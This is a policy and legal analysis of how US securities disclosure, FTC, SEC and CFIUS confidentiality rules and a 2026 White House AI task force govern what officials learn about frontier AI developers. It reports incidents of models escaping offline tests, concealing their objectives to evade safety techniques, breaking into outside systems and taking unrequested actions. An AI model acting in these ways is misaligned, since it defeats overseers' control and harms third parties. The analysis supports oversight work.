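The threat of lawsuits does more to keep a prospectus accurate. If a registration statement is misleading about something important, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Congress has protected companies from some claims over their predictions, but not over predictions in an IPO. A company going public, as Anthropic is, therefore has good reason to warn of every risk its lawyers can identify. Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO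 filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that these warnings make up about 30% of the filing.

### How courts decide what is material

Most of these duties cover only material facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a lower court's broader test, which covered any fact a shareholder "might" consider important, because it thought that test would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivial information.

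In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the same test to securities fraud and explained how to use it for events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then announced a merger. The Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so even an unlikely event can be material if it would transform the company.

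The Court also said in *Basic* that a company can stay silent about a fact it has no duty to disclose. A company can therefore keep a material fact secret for months, until a rule requires the company to report it or the company says something that would be misleading without it.

### Why a public danger may not count

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion believes one of its models has a 2% chance of helping criminals do $100 billion of damage to hospitals and power companies. The expected harm to the public is $2 billion. If the courts would make the developer pay for 5% of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, or 0.01% of its value. On those figures alone, its lawyers could reasonably decide that the danger isn't material.

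Judges don't reduce materiality to a calculation like this one, and the developer might lose far more from angry customers and new regulation than from damages. SEC staff have warned companies since 1999 not to assume that small percentages are immaterial. But the test still depends on how much the danger matters to an investor. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so a disaster that cost the world $50 trillion would be no worse for their investment than one that only bankrupted the developer.

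An investor with shares in thousands of companies, such as a pension fund, would lose money if one developer's model damaged the whole economy, and could argue that this danger is therefore important to it. The argument is economically sound, but companies normally judge materiality by the effect on their own shares.

Even when a danger is material, a general warning may be enough. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds over how it had described its security. Russian hackers had used the company to reach US government agencies. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claim that the company's general warnings about cyberattacks were inadequate. He recognized that very specific warnings could help attackers. He allowed a claim about a security statement on the company's website to proceed, but the SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

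A company takes a greater legal risk if it describes an event as a possibility after it has happened. In 2018 Alphabet learned that a bug in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data, but it told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let shareholders pursue fraud claims over those reports, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A developer can warn that someone might steal its model weights, but it risks a similar lawsuit if it keeps using that wording after a serious theft.

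### Annual and quarterly reports

The main duties after listing, and the changes that the SEC or industry groups proposed by autumn 2026, are:

| Document | Usual deadline | Information useful for security | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration statement, Form S-1 | Before the company sells shares to the public | Business, major risks, important contracts, who controls the company | Newly listed companies could use a shorter form for later share sales |
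| Annual report, Form 10-K | 60 to 90 days after the year ends | Updated risks and a description of cybersecurity governance | Less or no detail on cybersecurity |
| Quarterly report, Form 10-Q | 40 to 45 days after each of the first three quarters | Material changes in risks and lawsuits | One half-year report instead of three quarterly ones |
| Current report, Form 8-K | Generally four business days after certain events | Material cyber incidents | No special duty to report cyber incidents |

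If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, its first annual report will be due at the end of March 2027. Its chief executive and chief financial officer will have to certify the report. The company must also have procedures that bring important information to the people who decide what to publish.

Those procedures could help a developer know more about itself. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, a title insurance company, less than $500,000 because its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but the executives who made public statements about it hadn't been told the full story. A listed developer would need a procedure for engineers who notice that a model has escaped a test to tell the executives who sign the company's reports. Auditors and lawyers would check that the procedure existed, which could help prevent delays like Anthropic's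 two-month delay over its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Quarterly reports mainly cover finances. In SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter, the notes to the accounts take up 28 of the main report's 59 pages, while the sections on lawsuits and risk factors share one page with four other items. SpaceX refers readers to its previous quarterly report and its prospectus for a full description of the risks. An official who wants to know what has changed at xAI has to compare several documents.

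The SEC has proposed to make these reports less frequent. Brady, Breheny and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, explain that a company could tick a box on its annual report to file one half-year report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly ones. They call it potentially the most significant change to periodic reporting since 1970. SEC chairman Paul Atkins argues that companies and their investors should decide how often to report, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*. An accountant would still review the half-year figures and executives would still certify the report, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. The plan was still a proposal at the end of October.

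Half-year reporting could delay disclosure significantly for a fast-moving industry. If a material new risk emerged at Anthropic in September 2027, under the present rules it would appear in a quarterly report in mid-November. If Anthropic had chosen half-year reports, the next regular report would be the annual one, at the end of February 2028. A developer might have released several models in the meantime.

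Shareholders may also lose a way to request more disclosure. Current rules let them put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, such as a request that it publish a report on the risks of its AI. In September, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule that allows this. The change would matter less at Anthropic, where the founders have enough votes to defeat most proposals, than at a company where votes are widely spread.

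### What the cybersecurity rules require

In 2023 the SEC adopted two rules on cybersecurity. One of them, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of disclosure requirements, applies to the annual report. A company must describe any processes it has for finding and managing material cyber risks, including risks from its suppliers. It must also say which managers are responsible, what expertise they have and how the board oversees these risks. Form S-1 doesn't require this description, so Anthropic will first have to provide it in its 2027 annual report.

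These questions cover how a company organizes its security. An investor can learn that a developer has a chief security officer who reports to the board every quarter, but not how many employees can copy the weights. A well-protected developer and a badly protected one could therefore give similar answers. A government official could still use the disclosures to find the right person to call and see whether the developer uses outside assessors.

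The second rule, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would make the problem harder to fix. If a developer discovered a theft of weights on Monday, March 1, 2027, and decided a week later that it was material, it would have to report the theft by Friday, March 12.

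A theft of model weights would clearly be an incident under the rule, even if the thief took them from a cloud provider, because the definition covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns. It is harder to say whether the theft would be material. If a rival copied the weights and sold a cheaper version of the model, the developer could lose a lot of revenue. If a foreign intelligence service used them in secret, the theft might cost the developer almost nothing, though the danger to national security would be greater. The developer might still have to report that theft because of possible lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

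An escaped model fits the definition less well. An incident must endanger the company's own information systems or the data in them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the main victim was Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been listed, it could have argued that its own systems were never in danger. The SEC could have replied that a model that escapes an isolated test environment has already compromised one of OpenAI's systems. The rule would not apply if a model only concealed its objectives during a test or gave dangerous advice.

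In a letter of April 10, 2026, five trade associations, mostly representing banks, asked the SEC to rescind or narrow both rules, according to a summary on freewritings.law. They argued that Item 106 singles out one risk for detailed treatment when no other risk has its own rule. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same changes for foreign companies listed in the United States. The SEC had already been collecting comments on a joint petition to repeal the incident rule before that letter. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested a smaller change, simplifying the governance description, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

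Opponents of the incident rule, Item 1.05, have a good argument that early publicity can help criminals. In November 2023, shortly before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang reported one of its victims to the SEC for not disclosing the gang's attack. The case for keeping the rule is stronger for frontier developers than for banks, which already have to report serious incidents to their regulators. If the SEC repealed the rule, a listed developer would still have to correct misleading statements, but no federal rule would require it to disclose the theft of model weights as such within a few days.

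### When the government wants silence

A company can delay disclosure under Item 1.05 by up to 30 days if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC in writing. The Attorney General can extend the delay by another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by a further 60. In the example above, the full 120 days would move the deadline from March 12 to July 10. Any longer delay would need the SEC's consent.

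The Justice Department used this power after hackers took records of the calls and texts of nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers in April 2024. It approved delays in disclosure on May 9 and June 5, and AT&T announced the theft on July 12.

A company normally asks for a delay through the FBI, which needs to know what happened and why disclosure would be dangerous. The government may therefore learn much more about the incident than investors do, and much sooner, which makes the exemption one of the most useful parts of securities law for a security agency. But a company that thinks an incident is immaterial doesn't need a delay, so it has no reason under this rule to call the FBI.

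Rule 171 under the Securities Act and Rule 0-6 under the Exchange Act bar companies from including in their filings any information that a government agency has classified for national defense or foreign policy reasons. A statement from the agency takes its place. A developer's model weights aren't classified just because they are dangerous, since the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. But if the classified benchmarking process that President Trump ordered in June 2026 found that a model could attack power grids, the developer would have to leave the classified result out of its filings.

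The Exchange Act also has an exemption for companies' accounting records. If the head of a national security agency gives a company a written directive under presidential authority, the company can keep the matter out of the books and internal controls otherwise required by law. The directive lasts a year unless the agency head renews it, and the agency must report on such directives to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2006, President George W. Bush authorized the Director of National Intelligence to issue them. A developer with a secret government contract could use the exemption to hide payments, but the exemption doesn't permit it to lie to investors.

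Companies can redact ordinary trade secrets from the contracts they file if the redacted parts aren't material and the companies normally keep them private. None of these rules lets a company omit a material fact the SEC requires just because foreign spies might read it, but in practice its lawyers will describe the fact in general terms.

### What Anthropic told investors

In September, a month before Anthropic's filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the company's lawyers would handle human extinction as a risk to shareholders. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

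Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that increasingly autonomous systems might do harm at scale without anyone directing them, and that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

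The passages on Anthropic's own use of its models are more informative. The company said its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If a model misbehaved in that work, it could introduce weaknesses into the company's systems or into the training of future models. Anthropic also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well it had aligned them.

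This is a developer's unusually direct account of how it might lose control of its own work, and the law gives the company a reason to make it accurate. But in the passages Nolan quotes, Anthropic did not say how often its models had concealed their objectives, which models had done so, or what it had found when it looked. A government official would need those details to decide whether the problem was urgent.

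Anthropic was more specific about the four models that had escaped from a supposedly offline test. It first disclosed those incidents in this filing, because it was preparing for an IPO. Securities law would not have required it to publish them if it had stayed private.

The filing also gives outsiders a better idea of Anthropic's computing plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. By his count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash, about a sixth of those commitments, so it is counting on rapid growth, more fundraising or both. Like Microsoft's figure for OpenAI, the $800 billion figure is only a rough guide to how much computing the developer expects to need.

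According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He says the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. Officials could have guessed the plan from Anthropic's blog posts, but it is useful to have it in a document for which the company is legally liable.

The most precise information is about who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance shareholders' profits with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Strategic business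 partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

An outside shareholder, including a foreign fund, would therefore find it very hard to take control by buying shares on the stock market. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that the same structure makes it difficult for shareholders to replace directors and managers. Mowshowitz believes the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so a government might be wrong to regard the trustees as the final safeguard against a dangerous release.

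Anthropic also warned about risks from the government. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. A federal district court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company warned the dispute could damage its reputation however the case ends. Nolan also lists possible nationalization among the company's political risks.

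Stanciuc noted a related warning that Anthropic might face "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on AI safety. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic added that people could use its public statements about AI risks against it in court. Both warnings are believable, and they show why a listed company might say less about danger in future, since frank statements can attract regulators and lawsuits that a quieter competitor avoids.

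### What the critics wanted

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated aligning its models mostly as a routine technical problem. He thinks it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators in its offices but won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

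His complaint is more about emphasis than accuracy. The warnings about misbehaving models in internal use are direct and concrete, so a careful reader can see that the company takes the problem seriously. But readers will learn more about how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, than from these warnings. Nolan notes that Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, an estimate that a reasonable investor would surely want to know.

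Anthropic left its third-quarter results out of its October filing, and some critics accused it of hiding them. Mowshowitz rejects the accusation, arguing that the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and that the accounts in a prospectus have to meet a high standard. An updated filing followed within days, and it showed slower growth and higher costs, according to a headline on Fortune's *Anthropic* page for November 2.

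Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, instead criticizes the prospectus for presenting harms such as job losses and rogue agents only as risks to Anthropic, not to the people they could hurt. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once in passing and said nothing about workers losing skills because they depend on it. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would cover, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

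Chakravorti accepts that a prospectus exists to protect investors, so he wants a separate document. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to give its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort more than results. A better statement would help the public judge AI's effects on workers and customers. It would be a poor place for details about model weights or dangerous capabilities, because anyone could read it.

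### What SpaceX discloses about xAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, calls the company's registration statement one of the most significant views yet into the legal issues of running a frontier AI platform. That judgment is fair, but SpaceX said much less about how dangerous xAI's models could become.

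SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's Grok chatbot offers modes with fewer restraints, including a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, and that these raise the risk of explicit images, misinformation and abusive content. SpaceX also disclosed investigations into whether people had used its products to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and an Irish inquiry into its handling of personal data. It mentioned the FTC's chatbot study and warned that state laws on frontier AI could force it to restrict some features or delay new systems.

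SpaceX mentions model weights in a long passage about cyberattacks, as one of several kinds of intellectual property that could be compromised. It says that hostile governments and other attackers "in some cases succeed" in disrupting or getting into its systems or those of its suppliers. It does not specify in that sentence whether anyone has broken into xAI or what, if anything, they took.

At the start of its risk factors, SpaceX said that it mentions past events only as examples and does not mean to say whether any risk has or hasn't occurred. It gave a similar caution in its third-quarter report. A company can't use a disclaimer to excuse a seriously misleading statement, but this one makes the filing weak evidence about incidents, so an official who found no mention of stolen weights couldn't assume that the weights were safe.

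SpaceX disclosed more about its computing. It relies on natural gas turbines for much of its data centers' power, buys its AI processors without long-term contracts, and rents some computing from outside cloud companies under agreements it can't cancel. An intelligence analyst could use these facts to identify vulnerabilities in xAI's operations. SpaceX also plans to put AI computing in orbit, where it could not easily repair the equipment.

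Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that a shareholder group complained to the SEC that the filing didn't mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after SpaceX took over the company. Investors would want to know whether the people who built the models had left, and so would a security agency, because those people know how xAI trains and protects its models.

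SpaceX's size also affects what it has to report about xAI. An AI incident that cost $2 billion might be material to a standalone AI company but not to SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Alphabet can make the same argument about Google DeepMind, so the public may learn less about a developer owned by a very large group than about a standalone one like Anthropic.

### The unreleased model at a listed company

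Suppose the hypothetical developer is now listed. It still uses its model only internally, to find software flaws, and has told nobody outside the company. Securities law doesn't require it to announce that it has finished training a model, or to file a special report if the model has a dangerous capability.

The model might well be material as good news, since investors would want to know if it made the company's engineers much more productive. A company must describe in its annual report the development of new products and the trends that affect its results, if these are material. The developer might satisfy this rule by saying that it uses advanced AI in its own engineering and expects to develop more capable models, without disclosing that the model can break into widely used software.

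The company would have less room to stay silent in some situations:

- It sells new shares, and the existing prospectus would mislead investors if it didn't mention the model.
- It has said publicly that none of its models can find serious flaws, and then repeats or relies on that statement.
- News of the model leaks and the share price moves.
- A thief copies the weights and the company decides that the theft is material.

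The third case depends on the stock exchange's rules. Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list, requires companies to announce material information promptly, but lets them wait if they can keep it confidential and publicity would harm a legitimate business aim. Under those conditions, the developer could keep the model secret until news of it leaked, but executives who knew about it could not lawfully trade the company's shares if the information was material.

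Listing would make it harder for a developer to tell some investors about a model without telling the public. A private developer could describe the model to a foreign sovereign wealth fund in a sales presentation. Under Regulation FD, a listed company that gives material information to a shareholder who might trade on it must also give it to the public, unless the shareholder agrees to keep it confidential. The rule doesn't stop the company from telling a government agency or the makers of the flawed software.

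If the company did announce the model, it would probably do so for commercial reasons and choose which details to include. It might promote faster engineering but leave out the software flaws it had found, since publishing them before they were fixed would help attackers. The software makers would then still not know what to fix, even though investors would know that the company had a better model.

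## Whether the information reaches security agencies

A listed developer's reports are public, so they can be read by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and helps protect sensitive government networks. The answers companies give the FTC, the files CFIUS compiles during a review, and the records the SEC gathers in an investigation are more detailed, but they are confidential. A different law governs who else in the government may read each of these.

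The agencies with the most use for this information are the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps get software flaws fixed, and a Commerce Department center that tests AI models. None of them is a law enforcement agency, which is a serious obstacle to getting information from the FTC.

### FTC files are for law enforcement

Section 6(f) of the FTC Act bars the FTC from publishing confidential business information but lets it share that information with federal or state law enforcement agencies. An officer of the receiving agency must first certify that the agency will keep the information confidential and use it only for official law enforcement purposes.

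A second provision, 15 U.S.C. 57b-2, sets stricter rules for what companies hand over in an investigation, such as their answers to the October demands. An FTC official called a custodian takes charge of the documents and transcripts. Only authorized FTC officers and employees may examine them, unless the company consents. A federal law enforcement agency can get copies if it asks in writing, needs them for its own investigation or proceeding, and gives the same certification.

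The FBI could therefore obtain a developer's answers if it were investigating a foreign spy's theft of model weights. A 2001 law lets officials share foreign intelligence found in a criminal investigation with intelligence and defense officials, even if other laws would forbid it. Evidence of such a theft could reach the NSA that way.

The NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's testers couldn't use this route for a general assessment of what frontier models can do, because assessing a technology is not a law enforcement purpose. If the FTC learned about a dangerous model that broke no law, it would have to keep the details confidential unless the company agreed to share them.

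Section 6(f) probably limits what the FTC can share confidentially with the NSA, as well as what it can make public. Congress put an exception for law enforcement in the same sentence, and the FTC would hardly need that exception if it could already share with any agency. A government lawyer might still argue that the section only bars publication, and that a confidential memo to the NSA publishes nothing. That argument fails for investigation files, because section 57b-2 specifies who may examine them.

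One exception looks more promising, though the FTC would be taking a legal risk by relying on it. It lets the FTC give another federal agency company-level data from outside an investigation, such as answers to a 6(b) study, for "economic, statistical, or policymaking purposes". But it applies only to data obtained under section 3512 of title 44, which once dealt with data collection by independent agencies. Congress rewrote that chapter in 1980, and section 3512 now covers something else.

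The FTC may give confidential material to a congressional committee, though it must tell the company about the request. The intelligence committees could read a developer's answers that the NSA could not. The FTC must also send evidence of a possible federal crime to the Attorney General, under a 2006 law that expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

Suppose FTC staff discovered the hypothetical model that a developer uses only internally to find software flaws. Having such a model isn't a crime, and the confidentiality rules contain no exception for urgent dangers, so the staff could not send the list of flaws to CISA without the company's consent. They could ask for consent or urge the company to contact the software makers itself. A company under investigation might well agree, but it could refuse.

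### CFIUS and the SEC can share more widely

CFIUS may not make a company's filing public, but its confidentiality rule, 50 U.S.C. 4565(c), allows sharing for national security purposes. The Treasury Secretary, who chairs the committee, can authorize disclosure to any domestic government body or to the government of an ally or partner. The information must be important to the committee's analysis or actions, and the disclosure may go only as far as national security requires.

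The interested departments are often already on CFIUS, so the chair doesn't need to authorize sharing the information with them. The committee's nine voting members are the heads of the Treasury, Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and State Departments, the US Trade Representative, and the director of the White House science office. The Labor Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence take part without a vote. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, CISA is part of Homeland Security, and the government's AI model testers are in Commerce.

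An intelligence agency could probably use what it learned from a filing in a wider assessment of frontier AI, since section 4565(c) mainly limits disclosure and has few provisions on how committee members use the information. An agency outside the committee would need to connect its request to CFIUS's work. It could argue that the committee can't judge foreign investments in AI without knowing what the most advanced models can do.

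The SEC has the most discretion to share information. Section 24(c) of the Securities Exchange Act lets it share nonpublic records with anyone its rules allow, if the recipient shows a need for them and promises confidentiality. Rule 24c-1 allows sharing with any federal, state, local or foreign government agency and doesn't require a law enforcement purpose. The NSA could ask for OpenAI's confidential draft registration statement, or for technical records from a fraud investigation. But the SEC could refuse, and the NSA couldn't show a need for records it didn't know existed.

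| Material | Who else may receive it | Main conditions | Could the NSA use it for a general assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to an FTC study | Law enforcement agencies, Congress | Law enforcement use only, except for Congress | Only with the company's consent |
| FTC investigation files | Law enforcement agencies, Congress | A written request for the agency's own investigation, except for Congress | Only with the company's consent |
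| CFIUS filings | Member agencies; others if the chair authorizes it | Important to CFIUS's work and necessary for national security | Probably |
| Nonpublic SEC records | Any government agency the SEC approves | A need for the records and a promise of confidentiality | Yes, if the SEC agrees |

The FTC has asked developers the most relevant questions but can share the answers with the fewest people. CFIUS can share almost everything with security officials but has information only about developers with foreign investors.

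### Who could understand a technical answer

Officials can make little use of test results if they can't tell an alarming score from an ordinary one. The FTC employs mainly lawyers and economists. The small staff of its Office of Technology, set up in 2023, can explain how a company collects data or designs a chatbot, but judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes different skills.

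The FTC could borrow a specialist from a scientific agency. The specialist could probably read the files while working for the FTC, but couldn't take the contents back to their own agency afterwards.

Lawyers and accountants review most of the filings the SEC receives. In February 2025 the agency also created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit of about 30 fraud specialists and lawyers. They are well suited to finding out whether a company lied about its product, but less suited to judging how dangerous an honestly described product is.

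CFIUS has the widest expertise. It can draw on the Treasury's new technical office, the Energy Department's national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department's cyber specialists. The NSA and the Commerce Department's center already test models before release under the voluntary June 2026 order, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The NSA and the center would understand a developer's answers to the FTC better than almost anyone at the FTC, but the law prevents them from seeing those answers.

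### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that brings some of these officials together. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton; FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

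Edwards (2026) notes in *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'* that Clayton chaired the SEC before he moved to intelligence. He therefore knows securities disclosure well, and his present office prepares the threat analyses that CFIUS uses. Between them, Clayton and Ferguson have experience of all three powers. Their harder task may be political, since Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes the job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

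The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end around February 12, 2027. The members commissioned a report from the President's outside science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

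*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on a White House account, that they did not discuss any new laws or rules. Clayton chairs the group and helps run its work on the September accord, the pledge AI companies signed at the White House. Michael is building the system developers would use to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

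The accord itself would give the government little information. The companies promised to monitor their models, create an internal team to verify the controls, hire an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee repairs. As Edwards describes them, none of these promises requires a company to send anything to a government agency.

### What Ferguson may tell Clayton

Ferguson's place on the task force doesn't change who may read the FTC's files. The law limits access to the FTC's own officers and employees, and serving on the task force with the FTC's chairman doesn't make Clayton one of them. The task force isn't a law enforcement agency either, so it can't give the certification that the FTC would need to share them. If Ferguson described a developer's confidential answers at a meeting, he could be breaking the law.

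Clayton does have one argument for access. The National Security Act gives the Director of National Intelligence access to national intelligence that any federal agency collects, "except as otherwise provided by law". Section 57b-2 does not override any statute that authorizes disclosure to another federal agency, so each law appears to give way to the other. But a company's answers in a consumer protection case are hardly "intelligence" in the ordinary sense, so a cautious FTC lawyer would probably still refuse to share them.

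A presidential order can overcome an agency's reluctance to share information, but it can't override a statute that forbids sharing. In March 2025 the President told agencies to give designated federal officials access to unclassified records to remove "information silos", but only as far as the law allowed.

The shared leadership could still help in lawful ways. Clayton's staff could tell Ferguson which questions about model weights would matter to an intelligence agency, and the FTC could include them in its next demand if they were relevant to a possible violation. Ferguson could also suggest that a company send the same documents directly to the NSA. The FTC's confidentiality rules don't prevent a company from sharing its own records, so this may be the quickest solution when a company is willing to cooperate.

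Information could also travel in the other direction. An incident report that a developer sends to the task force could reach an agency that is investigating the industry, because the head of that agency helps lead the task force.

### An instruction without a penalty

The task force took its first action on October 9, the day after Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted visa applications on the department's website. In a statement to Axios, the task force told AI companies to report such incidents and fix the problems. It said this was a national security obligation and not voluntary, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The statement did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement. The task force's leaders also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated",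 Stan reports.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the instruction a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The instruction's legal basis is doubtful, because a task force that the President created with a social media post can't bind private companies without a statute. The administration could perhaps have used section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but only by following that section's formal procedure. On November 30, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report when their models broke out of a test.

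The government's guidance was also less demanding than the White House statement. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The White House had called reporting an obligation a week earlier, so a company's lawyer could reasonably ask why the agencies had made it optional.

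A developer might obey anyway, because companies know that officials can hurt them in other ways. The government forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, and the Pentagon excluded the company as a supply-chain risk. The FTC could also argue that a company deceived its customers if it publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. These incentives are real, but they depend on how the administration chooses to act, and a company can't know in advance how late a report can be before officials retaliate.

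The voluntary guidance is more useful than the instruction in one respect, because it defines what to report. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, and asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause before they restart a system. Companies can share what they learn with NIST, the NSA and CISA, which are much better placed to use it than the FTC.

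But neither document would reveal the hypothetical flaw-finding model. Its engineers told it to look for flaws and it did, so there was no control incident. The guidance is about models that disobey, but an obedient model can be just as important to a security agency.

State laws do require developers to report incidents, but only a narrow class of them. California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet it.

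### The offer to limit liability

The task force tried to make reporting safer for companies. At a closed White House meeting on November 12, which Ferguson attended, officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, for companies that report critical security incidents, according to Emergent. The officials said the old standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

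It isn't clear who would benefit from the advice. Emergent, a software company that also publishes AI news, describes it as an offer to AI companies. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters, says the officials discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI. If the offer was mainly for these organizations, which are the victims of such attacks, it would help the government learn what criminals do with AI, but would do much less to get OpenAI or Anthropic to report their own mistakes.

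Even if the offer includes developers, it is weak protection because the task force can only advise agencies, and each agency must still decide what to promise. A 12-month pause also does not give immunity. The government often has five years to seek civil penalties, so a company that reported an incident in December 2026 could face a case over it in 2028, unless the agency had promised never to use the report.

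The advice also can't bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or foreign regulators. OpenAI already faces suits from several states. Most federal appeals courts hold that if a company voluntarily gives the government a privileged report, it loses the privilege against everyone else, so a frank account sent to the task force might be shown to a jury.

Congress has offered companies better protection before. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies can send the government technical signs of a cyberattack, and regulators generally can't use them to take action against a company's lawful activities. The law expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it (Constantin 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). It also fits AI incidents badly, because it covers threats to computer systems, while a developer would often be reporting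 that its own model was the threat.

### Does enforcement make companies less candid?

As Hoefer points out, the problem is that people trying to prevent the next incident need the same information as anyone who wants to sue. A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were too weak.

In October, the FTC sent Anthropic its demand for documents six days after the company told the State Department about the visa applications. The FTC's investigation was already under way, so the agency wasn't punishing Anthropic for being honest. But the timing would still worry lawyers at another developer with an embarrassing incident, as would the fact that Ferguson helps to lead both the FTC and the task force.

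Enforcement can also make companies more open, because without it they face no penalty for staying silent. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. GovAI observes that the public has learned about recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the breached companies. It concludes that existing rules don't reliably ensure that incidents are reported or independently investigated.

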